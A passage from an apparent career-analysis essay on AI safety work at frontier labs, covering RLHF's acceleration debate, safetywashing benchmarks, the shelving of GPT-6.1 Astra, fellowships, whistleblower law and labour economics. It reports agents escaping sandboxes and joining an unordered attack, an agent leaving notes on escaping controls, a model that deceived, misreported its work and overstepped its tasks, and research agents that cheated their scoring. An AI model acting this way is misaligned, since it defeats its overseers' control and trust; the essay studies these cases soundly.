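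If they are right, making safety a separate career may be a poor way to divide the work. An engineer who designs an agent's permissions can prevent a failure that a researcher in another department could only describe. The security engineer Thomas Ptacek viewed the July attack in much the same way. In a comment that Willison (2026) reprinted, he said that an openly available model from 2025 could probably do something similar with the right tools, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes" (better-isolated test systems).

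Ptacek may be right about how the agents got out, but stronger containment wouldn't explain why about 700 agents joined an attack nobody had ordered. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report about another case at OpenAI, in which an agent apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's controls. Reuters couldn't link this case to the Hugging Face attack. If agents look for ways around safeguards, someone has to study why, as well as fix each vulnerability they find.

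Step-by-step release works only if the early failures are small enough to survive and outsiders get to see them. In 2026 the companies kept some of their strongest models internal or limited who could use them, and METR found that Anthropic had three internal models better than anything the public had seen. OpenAI also had no legal duty to publish as much as it did about the July attack.

If David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's safety culture is right, these companies may also do less ordinary safety engineering than the argument assumes. A graduate who wants to do this work should learn security, testing and reliability, and ask in interviews who can delay a launch.

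### Harms that already exist

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender think talk of future superintelligence is part of the problem. In March 2023, they and two co-authors of their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models responded to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They argued that the harm comes from the people and companies that use AI now, and they objected to the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose what they train on and take responsibility for what their systems produce.

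One advantage of this approach is that engineers can see whether they have succeeded, whereas nobody can count the catastrophes that an alignment researcher prevents. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had seemed accurate in testing partly because it used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. An engineer who finds a fault like that can fix it and count the patients who benefit.

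Narayanan and Kapoor also think that if AI develops as they expect, discrimination, surveillance, inequality and the loss of particular jobs matter far more than a machine takeover. The computer scientist Cal Newport reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, because he is tired of predictions and thinks existing technology gives people enough to worry about.

Bengio says people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it draws attention away from these harms. He replies that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of campaigns against child labour. He also thinks both camps need public oversight of AI companies, and that their quarrel helps the companies' lobbyists. His argument is persuasive about public debate but less so about careers, because an engineer who spends ten years on one problem can't also spend them on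 the other.

The July attack gives some support to both sides. For people who fear a catastrophe, it was a warning about much more capable agents. But it also did actual harm to a company, and Gebru and Bender's approach would hold OpenAI responsible, since it built the agents and ran the test, rather than blame a "rogue" AI.

Their view gives a graduate little reason to join a frontier company. Gebru's career suggests that insiders who work on present harms can meet the same resistance as those who work on catastrophic risk. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when a dispute over the language model paper ended her employment (she says Google fired her, while Google said she resigned). She then founded an independent research institute. Graduates who share her priorities could test the systems that employers, hospitals and police already use, or help a regulator or a union understand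 them. Those who take the company job anyway could start by finding out who labels the training data and what those workers earn.

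## Whether safety work inside a company lowers risk or speeds development

A technique that stops a model from misleading its users also makes the model easier to sell, and the revenue helps pay for a more powerful one. Safety work therefore lowers risk overall only if it removes more risk than it adds by speeding development. People who accept this test can still disagree about whether to join a frontier company, because they may estimate the two risks differently.

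Suppose a safety project lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points but brings dangerous AI forward by two weeks (all numbers here are invented). If each lost week of preparation adds 0.02 points of risk, the speed-up adds 0.04 points, and the project lowers risk by 0.06 points overall. If each lost week adds 0.08 points, the speed-up adds 0.16 points, and the project raises risk by 0.06 points overall. Whether the project makes the world safer therefore depends on how much people would have reduced the risk in those two weeks.

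The answer also depends on what would have happened without the project. If another team would have invented the technique a year later, the project added only one extra year of safety benefits and commercial use.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could train an AI by comparing samples of its behaviour. They used about 900 human choices between pairs of short clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. Christiano had planned to start with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people.

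Christiano wanted the basic method to be simple and to work, so that researchers could build on it by having AI systems help people judge work they can't check alone. He didn't expect the basic method to make superhuman AI safe.

To train a chatbot this way, developers usually take three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same request. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the "reward model", which gives any answer a score.
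3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in step 1. Without the penalty, the chatbot tends to find strange answers that fool the reward model.

If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. So the method trains a model to give answers people prefer, which is different from giving true or safe answers whenever the people judging can't tell which those are.

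OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 and published the result, InstructGPT, in 2022. Human graders preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model was much better at doing what people asked, though it didn't know more than the large one. This gave safety researchers good evidence that a fairly cheap method could bring a model closer to its users' intentions. It also meant that OpenAI could please customers more with a model less than a hundredth of the size. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

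After ChatGPT's success, Christiano defended the work he had done on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. His "wild" guess was that it put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, though not among the top ten, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought the benefits justified this small acceleration. Companies would have adopted RLHF or something like it once it mattered commercially, he argued, and doing it early gave safety researchers a base for harder problems and realistic failures to study. Few people were doing much to reduce the risk in 2018, so losing a week then mattered little. He also thought that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more sudden jump.

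Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thought RLHF had sped up AI development much more. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, mostly by attracting investment and starting a race between Microsoft and Google, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano estimated that the whole ChatGPT release had an effect of one to four weeks. At the lower rate used above, 0.02 points of risk per week, RLHF would have added at least 0.08 to 0.16 points by Habryka's estimate, while a speedup of a few days would add about 0.01.

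Christiano and Habryka disagreed mainly about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thought that training on good sample conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT took off because it was free and easy to use. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which insulted and threatened users. Commenters guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that the method was essential to a sellable product. Others replied that Microsoft might simply have used poor training data. The example somewhat supports Habryka's view, but one chatbot isn't enough to show whether the lack of RLHF or poor data was the cause.

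Christiano was judging his own work, but he conceded some points to his critics. He took more seriously the complaint that people worried about safety had helped train large language models at all. He had also expected the next generation of safety methods to become workable with models about a hundred times smaller than those they turned out to need, so the early start gained less than he had hoped.

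80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, but says there is a lot of controversy about which research has done so. RLHF is a hard case because its safety and commercial benefits come from the same change in the model. An engineer offered similar work could ask whether the company would fund it anyway to improve the product. If so, someone else will probably do it soon, and the engineer could contribute more elsewhere.

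### Which safety tests track general ability

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without RLHF. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) instead measured whether generally more capable models also do better on safety tests. If they do, a company can train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which the researchers, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, call safetywashing.

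Researchers gave 26 chat models 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score, weighted to best capture how the models differed. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

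| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that graders like | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
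| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they were also more likely to flatter users and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Whether a test tracked capability could depend on the formula used to score it. One common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, and another at only 20.1%, because the first also rewards a model for being right.

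The bias test BBQ includes unambiguous questions as a control. Ren and colleagues report that scores on those questions correlated with capability at 76.8%, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a measure of safety. They also say people tend to count work as safety research because a safety team did it, even when the same paper from another team would look like ordinary capabilities research.

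Some advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. If better models will make fewer factual mistakes anyway, a researcher who reduces those mistakes mostly just brings the improvement sooner, and probably helps the product too. By this reasoning, a recruit should prefer work on sycophancy or weapons knowledge to work on general helpfulness.

The correlations can't show how much any research project speeds up development, because they compare finished models rather than the work that went into them. Companies that can afford the most compute also tend to employ the most people to improve their models' behaviour, so some of the apparent effect of scale may come from safety work. The researchers acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. If the standard alignment tests mainly measure capability, the problem may be the tests more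 than alignment research. The researchers go further and call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for choosing research topics.

Later work mostly supports the claim that safety doesn't automatically improve with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie under pressure, and found that honesty fell as training compute rose across 27 models (a correlation of about −60%), although larger models got more facts right. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety.

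But a trend can reverse from one generation of models to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares Google's larger Pro models with its smaller Flash models. The larger model was more sycophantic in Gemini 2.5, in line with the 2024 results, but slightly less sycophantic than the smaller one in Gemini 3.0. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), an overview of such trends, reports that some safety properties improve with scale, some worsen, and many stay flat or give mixed results.

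In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with more academic knowledge were better at completing customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety, across 21 models). The correlation with safety shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40 models. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests among seven models also disappeared among 18. The 2024 study had only 26 chat models, so its weaker correlations deserve some caution.

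Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. They had few models per company and don't claim to know the cause. Still, one would expect such differences if developers' choices after pretraining affect safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) supports this more directly. It found that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have. This is encouraging for people who want to join, because it means a safety team can make agents safer in ways that a bigger training run wouldn't.

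### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A safety team can find a problem and still fail to lower the risk if managers release the model anyway. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when this could be unsafe. One improvement was that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. This persistence may be related to the faults,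 because an agent that keeps trying has more chances to do something it shouldn't, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done. Jain also said it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The original Wall Street Journal report didn't identify those evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed.

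Jain explained the decision, but it is unclear from these reports who made it or whether anyone argued for releasing the product. The safety team may have had the power to block the release, or it may have persuaded Sam Altman or other executives to stop it. These details matter to an applicant because a team with a veto can stop a launch even when executives want to go ahead.

OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to hold the model back. Customers won't hand long tasks to an agent that misreports its work. OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face and for an incident in which one of its models got into an Australian health database, and another failure so soon would have harmed the company further. The tests still mattered, because without them executives might not have known about the problem until users found it. But safety staff succeeded when the company's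 interests also favored holding the model back, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen if those interests favored release.

The cancellation kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public but didn't necessarily end its use inside OpenAI. Jain said the company wants its models to be safe internally as well, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. This suggests a model can fail the release test and still be acceptable for internal work. OpenAI didn't announce that it would delete Astra or stop using it to help with research. A spokesperson said other new models would come out soon, and *HEARSAYBENCH*, from October, includes results for a model called GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI seems to have continued with the 6.1 generation.

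### When staff say they were overruled

In July 2024, OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be true if staff completed every required test but had too little time to think about the results.

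Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI that May, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute, although the company had pledged 20% of its compute to the team's work. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He didn't dispute the complaint about compute in that reply.

OpenAI documented another case itself. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, partly by training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason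 to block future releases. Seventeen months later it cited such problems as its reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have learned from the mistake, but it was also under far more public pressure by then.

We can't tell from these cases how often safety staff prevail. Staff at each of two companies might raise 20 serious objections in a year. At one, managers accept 15 and fix the problems quietly, reject four, and cancel one launch in public. At the other, managers reject 19 and cancel one launch in public. Outsiders see one cancelled launch at each company, unless someone resigns or talks to a journalist. Staff may also stop raising objections they expect to lose, and engineers may fix a model early because they know it will face a hard test. There is little record of either, even inside the company.

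An applicant can get better evidence than the public has by asking a safety team about a recent recommendation that cost the company money and how managers responded. The answers would mean little unless several people gave consistent ones, and confidentiality may prevent them from answering.

### How the kinds of safety work compare

Training models to behave well is the kind of safety work most likely to speed up development, because customers pay for well-behaved models. For example, a researcher who taught GPT-6.1 Astra to stay within its instructions and report its work honestly would make it safer, but would also remove OpenAI's stated reason for not selling it. The work would still be worthwhile if OpenAI would otherwise have released the model with its faults or kept using it internally. Training a model to refuse to help with weapons has less commercial value, so it is less likely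 to speed up development, though it makes a powerful model easier to defend in public.

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model. Joe Rogero worries that this understanding could also help engineers make models more efficient. This has happened on a small scale, as when Stanford researchers designed a new language model architecture in 2022 partly with the help of simple memory tasks that Anthropic's interpretability team had studied. Most interpretability findings have no such obvious use. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their correlations can't settle the question. Interpretability work is probably less likely than behaviour training to speed up development, but a given project is also less certain to make any model safer.

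Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, usually without improving it. Their work can slow a release, as it did in September 2026. It can also speed one up, since a good result gives managers a reason to go ahead, and developers can train the next model to score well on the same test. A bad test does harm if people trust it. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a test in which a model has to tell safe records of agents' actions from unsafe ones. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1 and beat five of the 21 real models without distinguishing any of the records. Finding such a flaw lowers the risk of false confidence and does almost nothing for capabilities.

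Security work that prevents the theft of a model is the least likely of the four to speed up development overall, because it doesn't make the model more capable and it stops rivals from catching up without doing the research. The effect of containment work is less clear. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards, so an engineer who builds a better-isolated test system may help training resume sooner. If the company would have resumed anyway with weaker safeguards, the engineer has reduced the risk without speeding up development much. If it would have waited for better safeguards, the engineer has shortened the pause, and the benefit depends on how much safer the new system is.

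## Whether a beginner can do useful safety work

A graduate who has chosen security work or evaluations still has to find an employer who will hire a beginner. There are few positions. Glass.ai counted only 373 safety staff at four leading companies, and some safety teams want people who already understand frontier models. Beginners can start with a research fellowship instead, spending a few months on one project with an experienced mentor. If it goes well, they finish with a paper and a reference.

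### Getting in

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis that appears to be the programme's own, counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and 126 offers, or 5.7%. A language model rejected about a tenth at the start. The biggest cut came next, when a language model graded the remaining applications and about 60% went no further. Mentors chose from the 804 applicants who were left.

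In MATS's most popular track, empirical research, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then reduced the research part by 15% if the applicant's experience was only loosely related to the project, and by 40% if it was distant. An engineer who scored 80 out of 100 in all three areas would keep the full 80 if their experience was directly relevant, but fall to 64 if it was distant. Doing a small safety project before applying is therefore probably one of the best uses of an applicant's time.

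Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its Fellows Program since early 2025, and that the program doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or previous machine learning experience. It doesn't report the number of applicants, so outsiders can't calculate the odds of getting in.

The two programmes pay very differently. The terms below come from MATS's summer and autumn announcements and, for Anthropic, the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. OpenAI's early-career research job is listed for comparison.

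| Route | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000, plus housing, meals and travel |
| MATS extension | 6 to 12 months | $7,680 a month |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week |
| OpenAI early-career research | Full-time job | $295,000 a year plus equity |

MATS advertises that over 80% of fellows get the extension, but its *Autumn 2026* page gives the figure as roughly 80% of those who *applied* for it in recent cohorts. Applicants counting on a full year of funding may want to ask MATS which figure is right.

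A doctorate is the slow route, and usually takes four to six years. Government institutes and nonprofits also hire, and a fellowship such as MATS can lead to jobs there, because it draws mentors from the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Redwood Research as well as from the companies. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, says METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that rate the list would take about four to eight years. But METR may mostly need people who can run a project alone, rather than beginners.

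### Where fellows go

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. The figure excludes more recent alumni and doesn't show how many of the other 20% moved into capabilities research. MATS's most detailed source on careers, an analysis of a 2025 alumni survey, doesn't show this either. It counts alumni at frontier companies, but many of them presumably do safety work there. Only 123 alumni responded, and successful ones were more likely to respond, according to the analysis. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

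Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to do full-time safety work there. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) notes that the company does not guarantee fellows a job. Anthropic's figure counts only the first job fellows took afterward. Some may have changed teams since, and people's beliefs can change while they work at a company.

Some fellows have done useful work. One developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreak after seeing only a handful of attacks, which Anthropic calls a key component of its safeguards for more dangerous models. The fellowships also produced Petri, a tool that tests a model's behaviour over long conversations. Other researchers have since used it. Anthropic chose these examples, so they show what a good fellow can do with a good mentor and about $15,000 of computing a month. The typical project may achieve much less, although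 over 65% of fellows have published something.

### Learning first or helping now

80,000 Hours argues that career capital can matter more than direct impact for a graduate. This argument assumes the graduate will have time to use what they learn. In 2026 the group published Todd's book, which it describes as "a completely revised and updated edition" of its career guide, with a much larger section on AI.

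Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Todd for the group in May, summarises his three scenarios, which range from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Todd doesn't think everyone should plan for the fastest scenario. A new graduate has much less influence on events now than a senior official does, and may reasonably plan for a later date. But he also recommends ways to move into AI safety within months: a short course, conversations with people at the organisations one wants to join, and a portfolio project to show them.

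An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on timing. Suppose a beginner who takes a safety job immediately, and learns little there, does one unit of useful work a year. A beginner who spends a year on fellowships does half a unit that year and 1.5 units a year afterward. One who does a five-year doctorate does 0.4 units a year during it and 3 a year afterward. Work counts only until AI takes over the research or people can no longer influence events.

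| Route | Total if work counts for 3 years | Total if work counts for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Job immediately | 3 | 10 |
| Fellowships, then a job | 3.5 | 14 |
| Doctorate, then a job | 1.2 | 17 |

If these are the only two possibilities, the fellowships are better than the doctorate when the chance of the three-year case is above 57%. Work also arguably matters more if time is short, because fewer people will be ready. If each unit of work is worth three times as much in the three-year case, the threshold falls to 30%.

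Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. An engineer who agrees with him, and thinks human safety work would stop being useful at that point, should choose the fellowships. But that work might still be useful then, and Clark works for a company that is trying to automate research. Someone who thinks the three-year case has a 20% chance should prefer the doctorate in either version of the example.

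The result also depends on how much a doctorate teaches. If it raised output to only 2 units a year, its ten-year total would be 12, and the fellowships would produce more in both cases. However, doctoral students can leave early if AI starts to move faster, so the choice is less final than the table implies. The example does count against spending several years on skills that have little to do with safety, such as speeding up training runs, in the hope of switching later, because in the three-year case the switch never happens.

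### Whether AI already does the junior work

Learning a skill is also less useful if AI acquires it first. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, who was an Anthropic fellow, and his coauthors Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents the sort of project a fellow might take on.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours:

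1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a way to retrain the model.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method, and AI monitors checked the code for shortcuts such as training on the test questions.
3. It trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the new model, and the agent started again.

Each fault had three to five tests. Each test was scored by how far a method moved the original model towards a perfect result, as a share of the gap, so going from 50 to 80 out of 100 would count as 60%. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had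 never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours, and all had already written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The researchers turned the ideas into code and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

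Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150, so luck inflated it. Researchers at frontier companies might also have had better ideas, or more reason to work hard on them. On three of the seven faults, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities. First attempts often fail in research, so these failures may be due as much to the lack of a second attempt as to the people themselves.

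Another of their experiments is harder to dismiss. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. Agents in both groups could revise everything, and starting from the human ideas gave no detectable advantage.

The agents are also cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the chips for training. The researchers paid people $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

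In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it can't show that the unfinished version was nearly as safe overall.

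All of this worked because the faults already had good tests. Agents have no score to improve when a fault is new or too rare to measure, and progress is slow when a fault appears only after the model has worked for days. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight, an agent tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

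A graduate who hoped to spend the first few years testing fixes for well-known faults should probably make another plan. Designing tests for faults nobody has measured, or catching agents that cheat, looks safer for now. But these jobs require judgement, which researchers have usually acquired by doing the work that agents now do. Todd is fairly optimistic about jobs that AI can only partly do. He points out that radiologists are still in demand because reading images takes up only about a third of their time, and that engineers who review AI-written code are busier than ever. However, radiologists and good reviewers are already trained, so their success is little evidence of who will pay to train beginners.

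### Concerns and choices of team

A junior employee can't decide whether to launch a model, but may be the person who runs the test and sees the bad result first. A written concern with the transcripts attached is harder to dismiss than general unease. For instance, OpenAI's testers warned that an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A beginner who can turn a vague worry like that into a repeatable test gives managers a result they have to answer.

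Choosing a team is probably the bigger decision. In Anthropic's fellowship, mentors pitch projects and fellows pick among them, so even a newcomer can turn down work that mainly improves the product. Employees have less freedom because managers can move them to other teams. It makes sense to ask before accepting a job how often people change teams and who decides.

### The law on reporting wrongdoing

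Sometimes managers ignore a concern, or are the problem themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024 (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter saying that ordinary whistleblower rules protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared were not illegal.

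California's SB 53 now gives some employees specific whistleblower protection. Most of the law's duties fall on companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year, and it targets disasters that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage (METR, 2026). But late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, a court order against retaliation stays in force during an appeal, but the law doesn't make clear what damages an employee could win. An engineer would need to find out whether their own job qualifies before relying on the law.

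Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. According to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, companies will have to provide confidential channels for safety concerns and tell every employee about their rights through a posted notice or a yearly message.

There is still no federal whistleblower law written specifically for employees of AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to rush it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A House discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section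 against retaliation. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers and seem eager to investigate AI companies. Grassley is a Republican, but his bill has sponsors in both parties.

The Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a serious danger the company hasn't dealt with properly. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator or Congress. A company that retaliated could have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages, and a confidentiality agreement couldn't take these rights away.

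In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but list several gaps, some of which matter especially to people early in their careers. The bill doesn't stop an employer from retaliating through someone's visa, and it is unclear whether an employee could recover unvested shares. It also leaves out staff at independent groups that test a company's models, which might include fellows placed there. It protects engineers who report concerns to the authorities or within the company, but not those who go straight to the public.

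## How far one engineer's choice changes the pace

Whether an engineer slows AI development by turning down a job depends on what the company does next. The company might hire someone just as good, settle for someone worse, or leave the position empty. Economics offers a way to estimate the average effect across these outcomes, though people who argue about this tend to assume just one of them.

### Who takes the job instead

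When 80,000 Hours started, one of its key ideas was replaceability. It gave the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If someone else would have become the surgeon and saved most of those patients, the surgeon's counterfactual impact is much smaller than 100 lives. The same argument suggests that an engineer who takes a harmful job at a frontier company with a queue of applicants does almost no harm.

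Benjamin Todd retracted much of this in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He admitted that the group had sometimes talked as if a person's direct impact were close to zero and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs, and he apologised. He wrote that the argument shows someone's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and that a very harmful job would still do a lot of harm even if the true effect were half as large.

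Todd pointed out that a company may not find anyone else at the same salary, and that the top candidate may be much better than the next. The high pay and fast hiring that 80,000 Hours cites are reasonable evidence that good people are scarce now. They are weaker evidence of how many more would come if pay rose slightly, which determines how much one refusal matters. Beginners don't seem scarce, judging by the competition for MATS fellowships.

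Todd also points out that the runner-up has to come from somewhere. If they would otherwise have joined a safety nonprofit, the refusal leaves that nonprofit without a researcher. If they come from a rival AI company, the rival has a vacancy to fill, and so on until someone joins from outside the field or a company gives up on filling a post. An engineer who wants to slow AI development should therefore consider how many people the whole field employs, because one company can fill its vacancy by hiring from another.

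### How many jobs a refusal removes

*What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, 80,000 Hours, 2014) uses textbook supply and demand to explain what happens when one person stays out of a field. Hiring becomes slightly harder and pay rises slightly. The higher pay attracts some people from other fields, but it also leads companies to offer fewer jobs.

Economists measure both reactions as elasticities, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. Let *S* be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1%. Let *D* be the size of the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the number of jobs falls for the same rise in pay. Suppose the field employs *N* people, and pay rises by a small fraction *p* after one person withdraws.

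1. On the supply side, the field loses one person and gains *S* × *N* × *p* newcomers, so employment changes by −1 + *SNp*.
2. On the demand side, companies cut *D* × *N* × *p* jobs, so employment changes by −*DNp*.
3. These are the same change, so *p* = 1/(*N*(*S* + *D*)).
4. Employment therefore falls by *D*/(*S* + *D*).

With *S* = 0.5 and *D* = 1, a refusal removes two thirds of a job. With *S* = 3 and *D* = 0.5, it removes one seventh. In the first case, a refusal in a field of 5,000 people who each earn $295,000 also raises everyone's pay by about $39 a year.

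No company reacts to $39 or hires two thirds of a person, but O'Keeffe-O'Donovan argues that the fraction is an average. If 1,000 extra workers would change the market, one worker has a thousandth of that effect in expectation, even though most individual decisions change nothing and a few lead a company to open or close a post.

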